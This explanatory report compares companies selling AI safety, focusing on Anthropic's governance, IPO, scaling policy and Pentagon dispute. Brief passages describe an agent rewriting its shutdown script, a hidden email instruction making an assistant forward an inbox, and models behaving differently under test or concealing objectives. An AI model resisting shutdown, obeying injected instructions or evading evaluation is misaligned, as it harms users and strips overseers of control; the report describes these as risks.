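# AI companies that compete on safety: developers, spinouts, testers and governance vendors compared

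## What it means for an AI company to compete on safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It began as a research subject, and companies now also advertise and sell it. These companies range from developers of the most capable models to small firms whose software checks customer-service chatbots for mistakes. They all use the word "safety" but often mean different things by it, so comparing them requires knowing what each promises to prevent.

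### Five meanings of one word

The most ambitious promise is to prevent catastrophe or loss of control, where an AI system causes harm on a vast scale or its operators can no longer stop it. A small-scale example of lost control would be an engineer telling an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to shut down for the night, and the agent rewriting the shutdown script so that it can finish its job.

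Preventing misuse means stopping people from using a system to do harm, as when a chatbot refuses to write a fraudster emails that look as if they came from a bank. Product reliability and user protection cover ordinary failures, such as an airline's chatbot promising a refund that the airline does not offer. Security against attackers means stopping outsiders from turning a system against its owner. For example, someone might hide an instruction in an email that makes an AI assistant forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Legal compliance mostly involves providing proof. A bank that uses a model to sort loan applications has to show an examiner who approved the model and how the bank tested it for discrimination.

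These categories overlap, since a model that helps a novice build a biological weapon is both a case of misuse and a possible catastrophe. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks differently, into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and loss of control. That grouping makes sense for a scientist, since both are failures of the system itself, but a customer who wants fewer wrong answers and a donor worried about loss of control will go to quite different organisations.

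### Who sells safety and who pays for it

| Kind of company | What it does | Who mostly pays | For which kind of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | Trains the most capable general AI models | Subscribers, businesses that build on the models, investors or a parent company | Customers pay for reliability, security and control of misuse; work on catastrophe comes out of the general budget |
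| Spinout (Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab) | Starts afresh under people who left an existing developer | Investors, at least at first | Depends on the founders, from catastrophe to reliability |
| Third-party tester (METR, Apollo Research) | Evaluates developers' models from outside | Donors, governments, sometimes the developers | Catastrophe and loss of control, some misuse |
| Governance vendor (Credo AI) | Sells software that lists an organisation's AI systems, assesses their risks and documents compliance | Compliance, legal and risk departments | Legal compliance |
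| MLOps platform (Arize, Fiddler) | Sells software for deploying, testing and monitoring models in use | Engineering and data teams | Reliability |
| Agent-supervision startup (White Circle) | Checks what AI agents do while they run, and can block them | Businesses that deploy agents | Security, misuse and reliability |

Four of the five kinds of safety have customers with the money and a reason to pay for them. The fifth, catastrophe prevention, mostly doesn't. Instead, donors and investors fund it, or a developer does with money earned from selling something else.

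New Market Pitch, which sells market research to founders and investors, counted 54 equity rounds by specialised AI safety companies between January 2024 and May 2026, worth about $1.43 billion in total (*What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?*, 2026). The yearly amount rose from about $369 million in 2024 to $626 million in 2025, and companies raised another $439 million in the first five months of 2026. The count covers only companies that devote more than 80% of their activity to AI safety. It excludes frontier developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, general MLOps and cybersecurity firms, grants, donations to testers, debt, acquisitions, and rounds that were very small or of undisclosed size.

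The estimate's scope is also debatable. LMArena, a platform that ranks models largely by which answers people prefer, accounts for $250 million, more than a sixth of the total. Popularity with users may indicate something about reliability but very little about the other four kinds of safety. New Market Pitch also considers it unsettled whether security, engineering, compliance or risk teams will end up buying these products, which gives vendors a reason to use the word "safety" broadly.

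### Safety frameworks, evaluations and public benefit corporations

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Much of it consists of if-then commitments, such as adding certain security measures and monitoring if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a "High" tier that calls for safeguards and a "Critical" tier at which the company halts further development until its safeguards meet a set standard. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and found that outsiders had so far done little to assess compliance. The frameworks are also difficult to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks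 depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. In one that Anterola and colleagues rely on, AI agents attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network built for the test, and the testers record how far the agents get. The result measures skill in a controlled setting, not how often real attacks would succeed. Red-teaming is less structured. People try to make a system misbehave and adapt their attempts to what they find. If either method finds no problems, the testers may only have missed them. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in the two, so testers can miss a dangerous capability before release.

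A public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The duty is weaker than the name suggests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the members of the public who might benefit. The company must report on its progress to its stockholders every two years, but it need not publish the report or have an outsider certify it. To sue over the balancing, stockholders must together own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At a private company worth $100 billion, 2% is $2 billion, so Anthropic's public offering affects who can sue its directors.

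The public benefit corporation form gives directors freedom to consider more than price when they sell control of a company. A Delaware court ruled in July 2026 on MPower Financing, a student lender and public benefit corporation that had accepted rescue financing from two of its existing lenders. The terms let the lenders convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with $15.50 in the company's 2021 funding round, and raise their stake from about 25% to about 85%. Other stockholders sued. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) explains that directors who sell control of an ordinary company must seek the best price reasonably available, and that the court held this rule does not bind directors of a public benefit corporation. The court dismissed the case because the stockholders had conceded that the directors were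 disinterested and had not shown that the directors were uninformed. A board would therefore have a good defence if it turned down the highest bidder because the bidder planned to cut safety testing, and probably also if it considered the same facts and accepted the bid.

### Why buyers struggle to reward safety

Suppose that buyers would pay 100 for a safe AI product and 60 for an unsafe one. Half the products on sale are safe, and buyers cannot tell them apart. A sensible buyer then offers the average:

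0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80

If a safe product costs 85 to make and sells for 80, its seller loses 5 on every sale and leaves the market. Once buyers realize that only unsafe products remain, the price falls to 60. People who would have paid 100 for a safe product can no longer get one, even though it could be made for 85.

If a share *q* of the products is safe, buyers offer 60 + 40*q*, which reaches 85 only when *q* is at least 62.5%. A market in which most sellers are careful can therefore survive, but a modest number of careless entrants can make it collapse.

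The reasoning comes from the economist George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses a harsher example about used cars. The cars' quality *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at *x* and a buyer values it at 1.5*x*, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price *p* up to 2, only owners who value their cars at *p* or less will sell. The average car on offer then has quality *p*/2, which is worth 0.75*p* to a buyer, less than the price. Raising the price above 2 brings no better cars to the market, so nothing sells. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it drives out as well as what cheated customers lose.

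Used cars are a mild case, because the new owner soon finds out what he has bought. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term credence goods for goods whose quality a buyer cannot readily judge even after use. Economists have since used the term in two senses, which *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes. Car repair is a credence good in the first sense, because the customer can see whether the car runs but not whether it needed all that work. Tuna from dolphin-friendly boats is one in the second sense, because the customer knows what he wants but cannot see whether he got it.

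Customers can't easily judge how well a developer prevents catastrophes, because a year without one looks the same whether the developer was careful or lucky. With governance and monitoring software, as with car repair, customers often depend on the vendor to say how much checking they need, so they may buy too much or too little. Reliability is the easiest to judge, since an airline hears from its passengers when its chatbot promises refunds that don't exist. Ordinary competition should therefore improve reliability tolerably well but do a poor job of preventing catastrophe.

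Even perfectly informed buyers would not solve the whole problem, because most of the people a catastrophe would hurt are not the developer's customers, and customers have little reason to pay for their protection. A developer that holds back while its rivals do not also bears the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. According to Google DeepMind's own framework, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, its measures protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection.

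*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people choose among AI systems of uncertain quality. Participants did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews and could hand each decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them bad. Without any information about the systems, they used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common, and they learned little over ten rounds. Showing each system's accuracy, while hiding a second score for the quality of its data, helped enough to offset a doubling of the number of bad systems. Even with full information, participants underused good systems, delegating only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. Buyers would presumably do worse at judging whether an AI is safe from catastrophic failures, because they can't check that afterwards as they can check accuracy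 on hotel reviews.

### What could make a safety claim believable

Akerlof observed that institutions such as guarantees, brand names and licences develop to counter this kind of uncertainty. For AI companies, the main candidates are outside inspection, warranties, costly signals and law.

Inspection lets buyers rely on an expert's knowledge instead of guessing. In the example above, it is worthwhile if it costs less than 15 per product, the difference between the 100 that buyers would pay for safety and the 85 that safety costs. But the inspector must have enough access to judge the product and be free to report the findings. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments rely on public information, and when assessors get confidential material, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

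A warranty moves the loss from an unsafe product to the seller. If sellers had to refund 40 whenever a product proved unsafe, buyers could offer 100 for any product. The seller of a safe product would keep its profit of 15, and the seller of an unsafe one would be left with 60 of the price. Armilla AI, which offers assurance and warranties for AI products, raised $4.5 million in 2024, according to New Market Pitch.

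In a laboratory market with 936 participants, Dulleck and colleagues found that making sellers liable for providing good enough quality made the market much more efficient. Letting buyers verify what sellers had done helped little, as did letting sellers build a reputation. Competition lowered prices, but without liability sellers still often provided too little. This is awkward for the AI industry, which relies heavily on reputation and disclosure. The results apply only partly to AI, however, because the experimenters could enforce liability perfectly and buyers could see when a product had failed them. An AI company also could not compensate people for a catastrophe.

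A costly signal is an act that only a careful company can afford, such as delaying a profitable release until testing is complete. That condition is hard to meet in the example, where a seller of safe products loses money at a price of 100 if it spends more than 15 on the signal. A seller of unsafe products gains 40 by passing for safe, so the same signal has to cost it more than 40. Publishing a page of principles costs both sellers almost nothing, so a test of whether a claim is genuine has to look at what the company gave up.

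The law can require safety practices that customers don't reward. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, added by the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they deploy a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and lets developers redact trade secrets. Companies that break safety commitments that were once voluntary now face some legal risk. However, each developer defines its own thresholds, so a company can obey the law by following an undemanding framework.

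## Anthropic: a safety mission in a public company

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the frontier developer that has identified itself most closely with safety. Dario Amodei founded it in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. It went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so it now has to keep its safety commitments while answering to many investors who want a return.

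### The race to the top

Anthropic's founding argument, as Dubach (2026) explains in *Two Anthropics*, is that powerful AI will arrive whether or not careful developers build it, so careful developers should be among those building the most capable models. The argument also holds that these developers will compete on safety as well as capability, and that rivals will have to match them. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top".

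Being at the frontier is supposed to help in several ways. Some dangerous behaviour, such as a model hiding its aims from the people testing it, appears only in capable models, so researchers need those models to study it. A leading developer can also more easily hire good researchers and get lawmakers to listen. When it publishes a safety practice that works, rivals can no longer tell their customers and staff that the practice is unrealistic.

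Critics object that one more strong competitor speeds up the race that Anthropic worries about. Each time Anthropic releases a better model, OpenAI and Google have a reason to release their own sooner and spend less time testing. Anthropic replies that the race would go on without it, and that less careful companies would then lead.

A hypothetical calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the race carries a 20% risk of catastrophe without Anthropic, and Anthropic's presence speeds everyone up enough to raise the risk to 24%. If rivals copy enough of its safety practices to cut that risk by a quarter, it falls to 18%, which is lower than it would have been without Anthropic. If the copying cuts the risk by only a tenth, it falls to 21.6%, which is still above the original 20%. The argument that others would race anyway is a reason to think the initial increase is small,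 but it doesn't show that rivals copy the safety practices.

Anthropic once acted as though it took the objection seriously. *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) says the company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March, when it stood out less from the models already available to the public. By waiting, Anthropic may have given up the consumer lead that ChatGPT gained, so the delay is one of the better signs of a commitment to safety in the company's history. Anthropic has since competed to have the most capable model on the market.

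Some evidence suggests that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a similar document that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Dubach points out that regulatory pressure on all three could have had the same effect, and the British government did ask leading developers to publish such policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic also endorsed SB 53, the California law that now requires its main rivals to have a safety framework. Dubach suggests testing the argument by comparing how fast capabilities and safety practices spread among developers, and judges that capabilities were spreading faster up to May 2026.

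Dubach gives Amodei more credit for refusing two offers from OpenAI's board in November 2023. The board had just fired Sam Altman, and it offered Amodei the job of chief executive or a merger with Anthropic. Dubach considers the refusal the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made to show his sincerity. But a founder who cared nothing for safety and preferred to run his own fast-growing company would probably have refused too, so the decision gives outsiders little evidence of his motives.

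### Who controls Anthropic

The argument works only if Anthropic behaves differently from its rivals when safety conflicts with profit. Its status as a public benefit corporation doesn't guarantee that, so a lot depends on who chooses the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must file before selling shares to the American public, sets out five classes of common stock.

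| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | "Certain limited matters" only |
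| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires it |

The trust fills four of the board's seven seats and the general vote fills the other three, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that draws on the final prospectus. The founders' share outvotes all the Class A shares combined, so the founders and the trust between them choose the whole board.

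The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five people who are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic. It took over the board gradually. At first it could elect one of five directors, and it was to reach three in time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the steps depended on dates and on how much money the company had raised.

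At the time of the filing, the trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the fifth seat was empty. Anthropic describes the trustees as experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, but the four have stronger backgrounds in the other three fields than in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a critical reading of the filing, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

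The trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit, and must give the board's nominating committee advance notice. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, explains that Nasdaq exempts Anthropic from the usual requirement for an independent committee because the trust's power over the board makes it a company controlled by a single holder.

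The trust's power is also indirect. Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Suppose Anthropic planned to release a model on Friday and the trustees thought it dangerous. They could advise against the release, but to stop it they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them, and the directors would then have to overrule the chief executive. This process could work for correcting a company that drifts over several years, but it is slow for a decision due within days.

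An empty seat can weaken the trust further. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous author loops (2026), describes the board shortly before the offering, when one of the trust's four seats was vacant. The trust had the right to a majority, but the vacancy left three directors on each side, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties.

The founders' power comes much more from their special share than from their ownership stake. By Lichtenberg's account, each has about 240 million Class A shares, which works out at roughly 1.4% of the company, or a tenth for all seven. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of that. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* noted that without the special share they would have only a limited voice in a listed company. The special share keeps their portion of the general vote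 at 50.1%, even if they give away most of their wealth or the company issues new stock.

If most of the founders can't agree how to vote the share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors in one election. The trust's share has no expiry date.

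People have argued for years over who can overrule the trust. The essay *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently override or abolish it on terms that Anthropic had not published. Before the offering, an academic paper covered by Fortune (2026) made the similar point that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. In the autumn 2026 charter, loops found no such power and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

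After the offering, the people to watch are Anthropic's founders and employees. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. His summary doesn't give the size of the majority required or the decisions this power covers, and both matter a great deal. If a bare majority of staff were enough, the trust would govern only as long as the founders were content with it. If nearly all the staff had to agree, the power would be closer to an emergency measure. Either way, the employees casting the deciding votes would have mixed motives. Many own shares that would lose value if Anthropic stopped selling its best models, and some of those same employees are among the company's most worried critics.

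Going public did open up one other check on the directors. To sue over how the directors balance profit against the company's mission, stockholders now need only $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000 at the offer price, instead of a 2% stake worth about $30 billion. However, a stockholder could complain that the directors had spent either too much or too little on safety.

### The offering and what Anthropic told investors

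Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, selling shares at $83 each, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed that day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). They closed at $88.91 the next day. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, and Zinner estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from all these sales.

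Much of the money will go on computing power. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, out of roughly $900 billion over a much longer period. The proceeds would cover that first year with some $46 billion to spare, so Anthropic could afford to hold back a model for several months, but not for years if it is to pay the rest. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.2 billion, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025 but small compared with those commitments.

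Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, but neither has a vote in ordinary matters. The share structure protects the company from impatient shareholders, but it still has to pay its bills. Its contracts with suppliers govern when it can draw on financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner found no sign that a supplier has used its rights under these contracts to put pressure on Anthropic.

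In the filing's risk factors, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, picks out more specific warnings. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could therefore damage the work meant to detect it. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and Anthropic expects its ability to measure alignment may decline. It adds that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

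Companies write risk factors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and warning of a danger does not reduce it. The warnings are still useful evidence of what Anthropic believes, because it is legally liable for misleading investors. The warning about insurance also supports the earlier point that no warranty could cover a catastrophe.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was too reassuring. In his reading, it mentions extinction only briefly, treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so as to sound like a normal company. He also identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems improve AI systems. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, investors are paying Anthropic to succeed at the work that safety researchers find hardest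 to supervise.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Each level had security and deployment standards. If Anthropic's models reached a level before the company could meet that level's standards, it would have to pause training more powerful models until it could.

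The pause was central to the policy and applied regardless of what Anthropic's competitors did. Anthropic argued that it created the right incentive, because the company could return to building larger models only by solving the safety problem.

In October 2024 Anthropic rewrote the policy around capability thresholds, each requiring particular safeguards. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the Level 3 standards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic accepted the extra cost as a precaution, without having shown that the model crossed the threshold. Shortly before the release, however, it had narrowed the Level 3 security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

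Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of competitors. According to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (Perrigo, 2026), a Time magazine report, Anthropic will instead delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises a public roadmap of safety goals and risk reports every three to six months, with review by outside experts in some circumstances. Dubach notes that Anthropic calls the new framework non-binding and says it "can and will change".

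Anthropic gave several reasons. Its evaluations often could not show either that a model was dangerous or that it was safe, so the thresholds did not trigger clear decisions. Governments had come to favour competitiveness over safety rules. A single company probably could not meet some of the higher standards, such as protecting a model from the best-resourced state hackers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help nobody by stopping training while competitors carried on.

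The last of these is a serious argument. If Anthropic paused alone, less careful rivals might build the same dangerous models a few months later. But the argument was just as good in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and companies make such commitments because keeping them may later look unwise. The new condition is also easy to escape, because when several developers are close together, each can reasonably say that it isn't clearly ahead, and then none of them has to wait.

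Chris Painter of METR, an outside tester, saw an early draft. He welcomed the greater openness but worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that alerts people to it. He also took the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models.

Version 3.0 also has legal consequences, because SB 53 has held large developers to their own frameworks since January 2026. California could have tried to enforce a firm promise to pause, but it would be much harder to enforce a promise to delay that depends on the company's leaders holding two particular beliefs.

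The revision also weakens the "race to the top" argument, which depended on Anthropic setting a standard that rivals would feel pressure to meet. Anthropic now waits for its rivals before pausing. Mowshowitz likewise takes the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will accept evaluators working inside the company but will slow down at the frontier only if the whole industry does.

### When safety cost money, or might have

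Anthropic most clearly accepted a loss in its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic's terms banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had ordered every federal agency to give up Anthropic's products. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which threatened its business with companies that do defence work.

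Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" for criticising the government in public. In August the same court largely ruled for Anthropic. In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation the Pentagon made under a different law. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

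The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), explains that the court's majority accepted the government's view that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The same reasoning could apply to other developers that can adjust or restrict a model after selling it, even though they can use that ability to stop customers from misusing the model.

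The dispute is a convincing costly signal. The Pentagon contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, but the designation put far more at risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and said that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. A company that only wanted to look careful could have given way quietly. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. However, Anthropic showed only that it will accept commercial losses to prevent two kinds of misuse by a government. It may be less willing to accept them to prevent loss of control, since it dropped its promise to pause in the same month that it refused the Pentagon.

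The government also forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models on June 12, 2026, using Commerce Department export controls. The company restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats the order as part of a de facto licensing system, although the president's June executive order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Losing its leading products for nearly three weeks hurt Anthropic, but the company did not choose that loss, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's own priorities. It does show that a reputation for safety did not protect the company from an abrupt order.

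Anthropic has also tried to influence how heavily it will be regulated. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. As The Next Web recounts in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

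Some of this is reasonable. The government had just withdrawn Anthropic's best models, so the company has good reason to want a judge involved, and one national law is easier to follow than fifty state laws. But Anthropic claims that influence over policy is one of the main benefits of being at the frontier. Here it used that influence to propose rules that would make it very hard to stop a release, since evidence of an imminent catastrophe may come too late to act on.

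### Doubts among the staff

A developer's employees know things about its models that customers and regulators don't, and they usually lose money by criticizing their employer. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, although he judged current models to be low-risk.

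Nolan reports that Amodei himself puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, so these numbers are not a challenge to management. Coxon and Amodei disagree about whether a company that believes the risk is this high should keep building AI, and Coxon's resignation brings the argument back to the race to the top.

In November, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. These models are far more powerful than the ones the companies sell, and they proved hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside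 the company does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

"Many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them, so the report doesn't establish how common the view is. But it describes the situation for which Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in which a model's capabilities exceed the company's means of containing it. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to stop training stronger models until it could meet its own standard. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's leaders decide whether the danger is significant and whether they are far enough ahead to wait. Customers can't judge internal models, so they can't reward Anthropic for waiting.

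### Does a safety reputation sell?

The Pentagon dispute gave consumers an unusually clear choice between Anthropic, which had refused the government's terms, and OpenAI, which had signed a deal. In *ChatGPT uninstalls surged by 295% after DoD deal*, TechCrunch (2026) cited data from the market research firm Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the previous day on February 28. Claude downloads rose 37% on the day of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon and another 51% the next day, and Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store.

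So at least some people chose an AI product because of how its maker behaved, though how many did, and for how long, is harder to establish. A 295% increase in removals can still be a small number of people if few remove the app on a normal day. The news also gave Claude a lot of free publicity, and Anthropic had advertised during the Super Bowl earlier that month and released a new model. People who dislike government surveillance may have been expressing a political view, and may have had no opinion on whether Anthropic tests its models well.

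Businesses matter more to Anthropic's revenue, and the best-known surveys of them come from Menlo Ventures, an interested party because it is a large investor in Anthropic. For *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Menlo asked 600 American companies why they had switched models. Security and safety came first, with 46%, just ahead of price (44%) and performance (42%). Because that answer combines two concerns, it is limited evidence that a safety brand attracts customers. A bank worried about leaks of customer data would tick the same box as one worried about catastrophe, and there are probably far more banks of the first kind.

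Menlo's later work suggests that buyers chose models for their quality. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* estimated that Anthropic had 32% of business spending on access to models, ahead of OpenAI with 25%, and credited Anthropic's rise largely to programming, where Claude was especially strong. Only 11% of companies had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model by the same supplier. The insurer AIG, one of the customers Dubach mentions, reports that Claude made some of its underwriting work eight to ten times faster, a benefit a customer can measure for itself.

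Anthropic's 2026 revenue offers a rough way to tell the two explanations apart. Mowshowitz gives revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. Together with the $16.2 billion for the first half, this implies about $4.6 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Revenue thus grew by about 150% in the quarter after the break with the Pentagon, but growth fell by more than two-thirds in the third quarter, when Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon. Customers may have rewarded Anthropic's principles in the second quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several versions of Claude Opus and to OpenAI's impressive new model. If safety had been the main reason to buy Claude, a few disappointing releases should have mattered less.

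Dubach reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks a safety reputation no longer gives Anthropic a lasting advantage and now constrains it, through legal trouble, slower releases in some areas and customers it cannot serve. That may go too far, because safety work can also improve a product that customers already want, for example by making an agent less likely to delete files it was told to leave alone. But those customers are paying for reliability, and a developer unconcerned about catastrophe would have the same reason to provide it.

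An experiment could separate these effects by offering people the same model with different information about the company behind it and measuring what they would pay. The nearest evidence concerns other qualities of AI products. In *Consumers Are Willing to Pay a Price for Explainable, but Not for Green AI* (2022), König, Wurster and Siewert had people choose between hypothetical AI products with different features and prices. The choices showed that people would pay more for explanations but not for lower energy use. An explanation helps the person who buys the product, while lower energy use mostly helps everyone else. Preventing a catastrophe also mostly helps everyone else, so customers will probably leave Anthropic to pay most of the cost.

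## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: safety inside companies with broader aims

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had safety among their founding concerns, but neither now presents itself mainly as a safety company. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to a mass market. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which puts its Gemini models into Google's search engine, phones and cloud services. In companies like these, people who want to delay a model have to persuade colleagues who are responsible for revenue, so whether they succeed depends largely on whose approval a release needs.

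### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still formally controls it. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove all the directors of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that makes ChatGPT. The foundation also received about 26% of the company's shares in the reorganisation, slightly less than Microsoft. It therefore has a very large financial interest in the company it oversees, since its charitable budget grows with the share price, whereas Anthropic's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic.

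Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, set conditions for allowing OpenAI's reorganisation. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. This is stricter than public benefit corporation law, which ordinarily requires directors to balance competing interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require further safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

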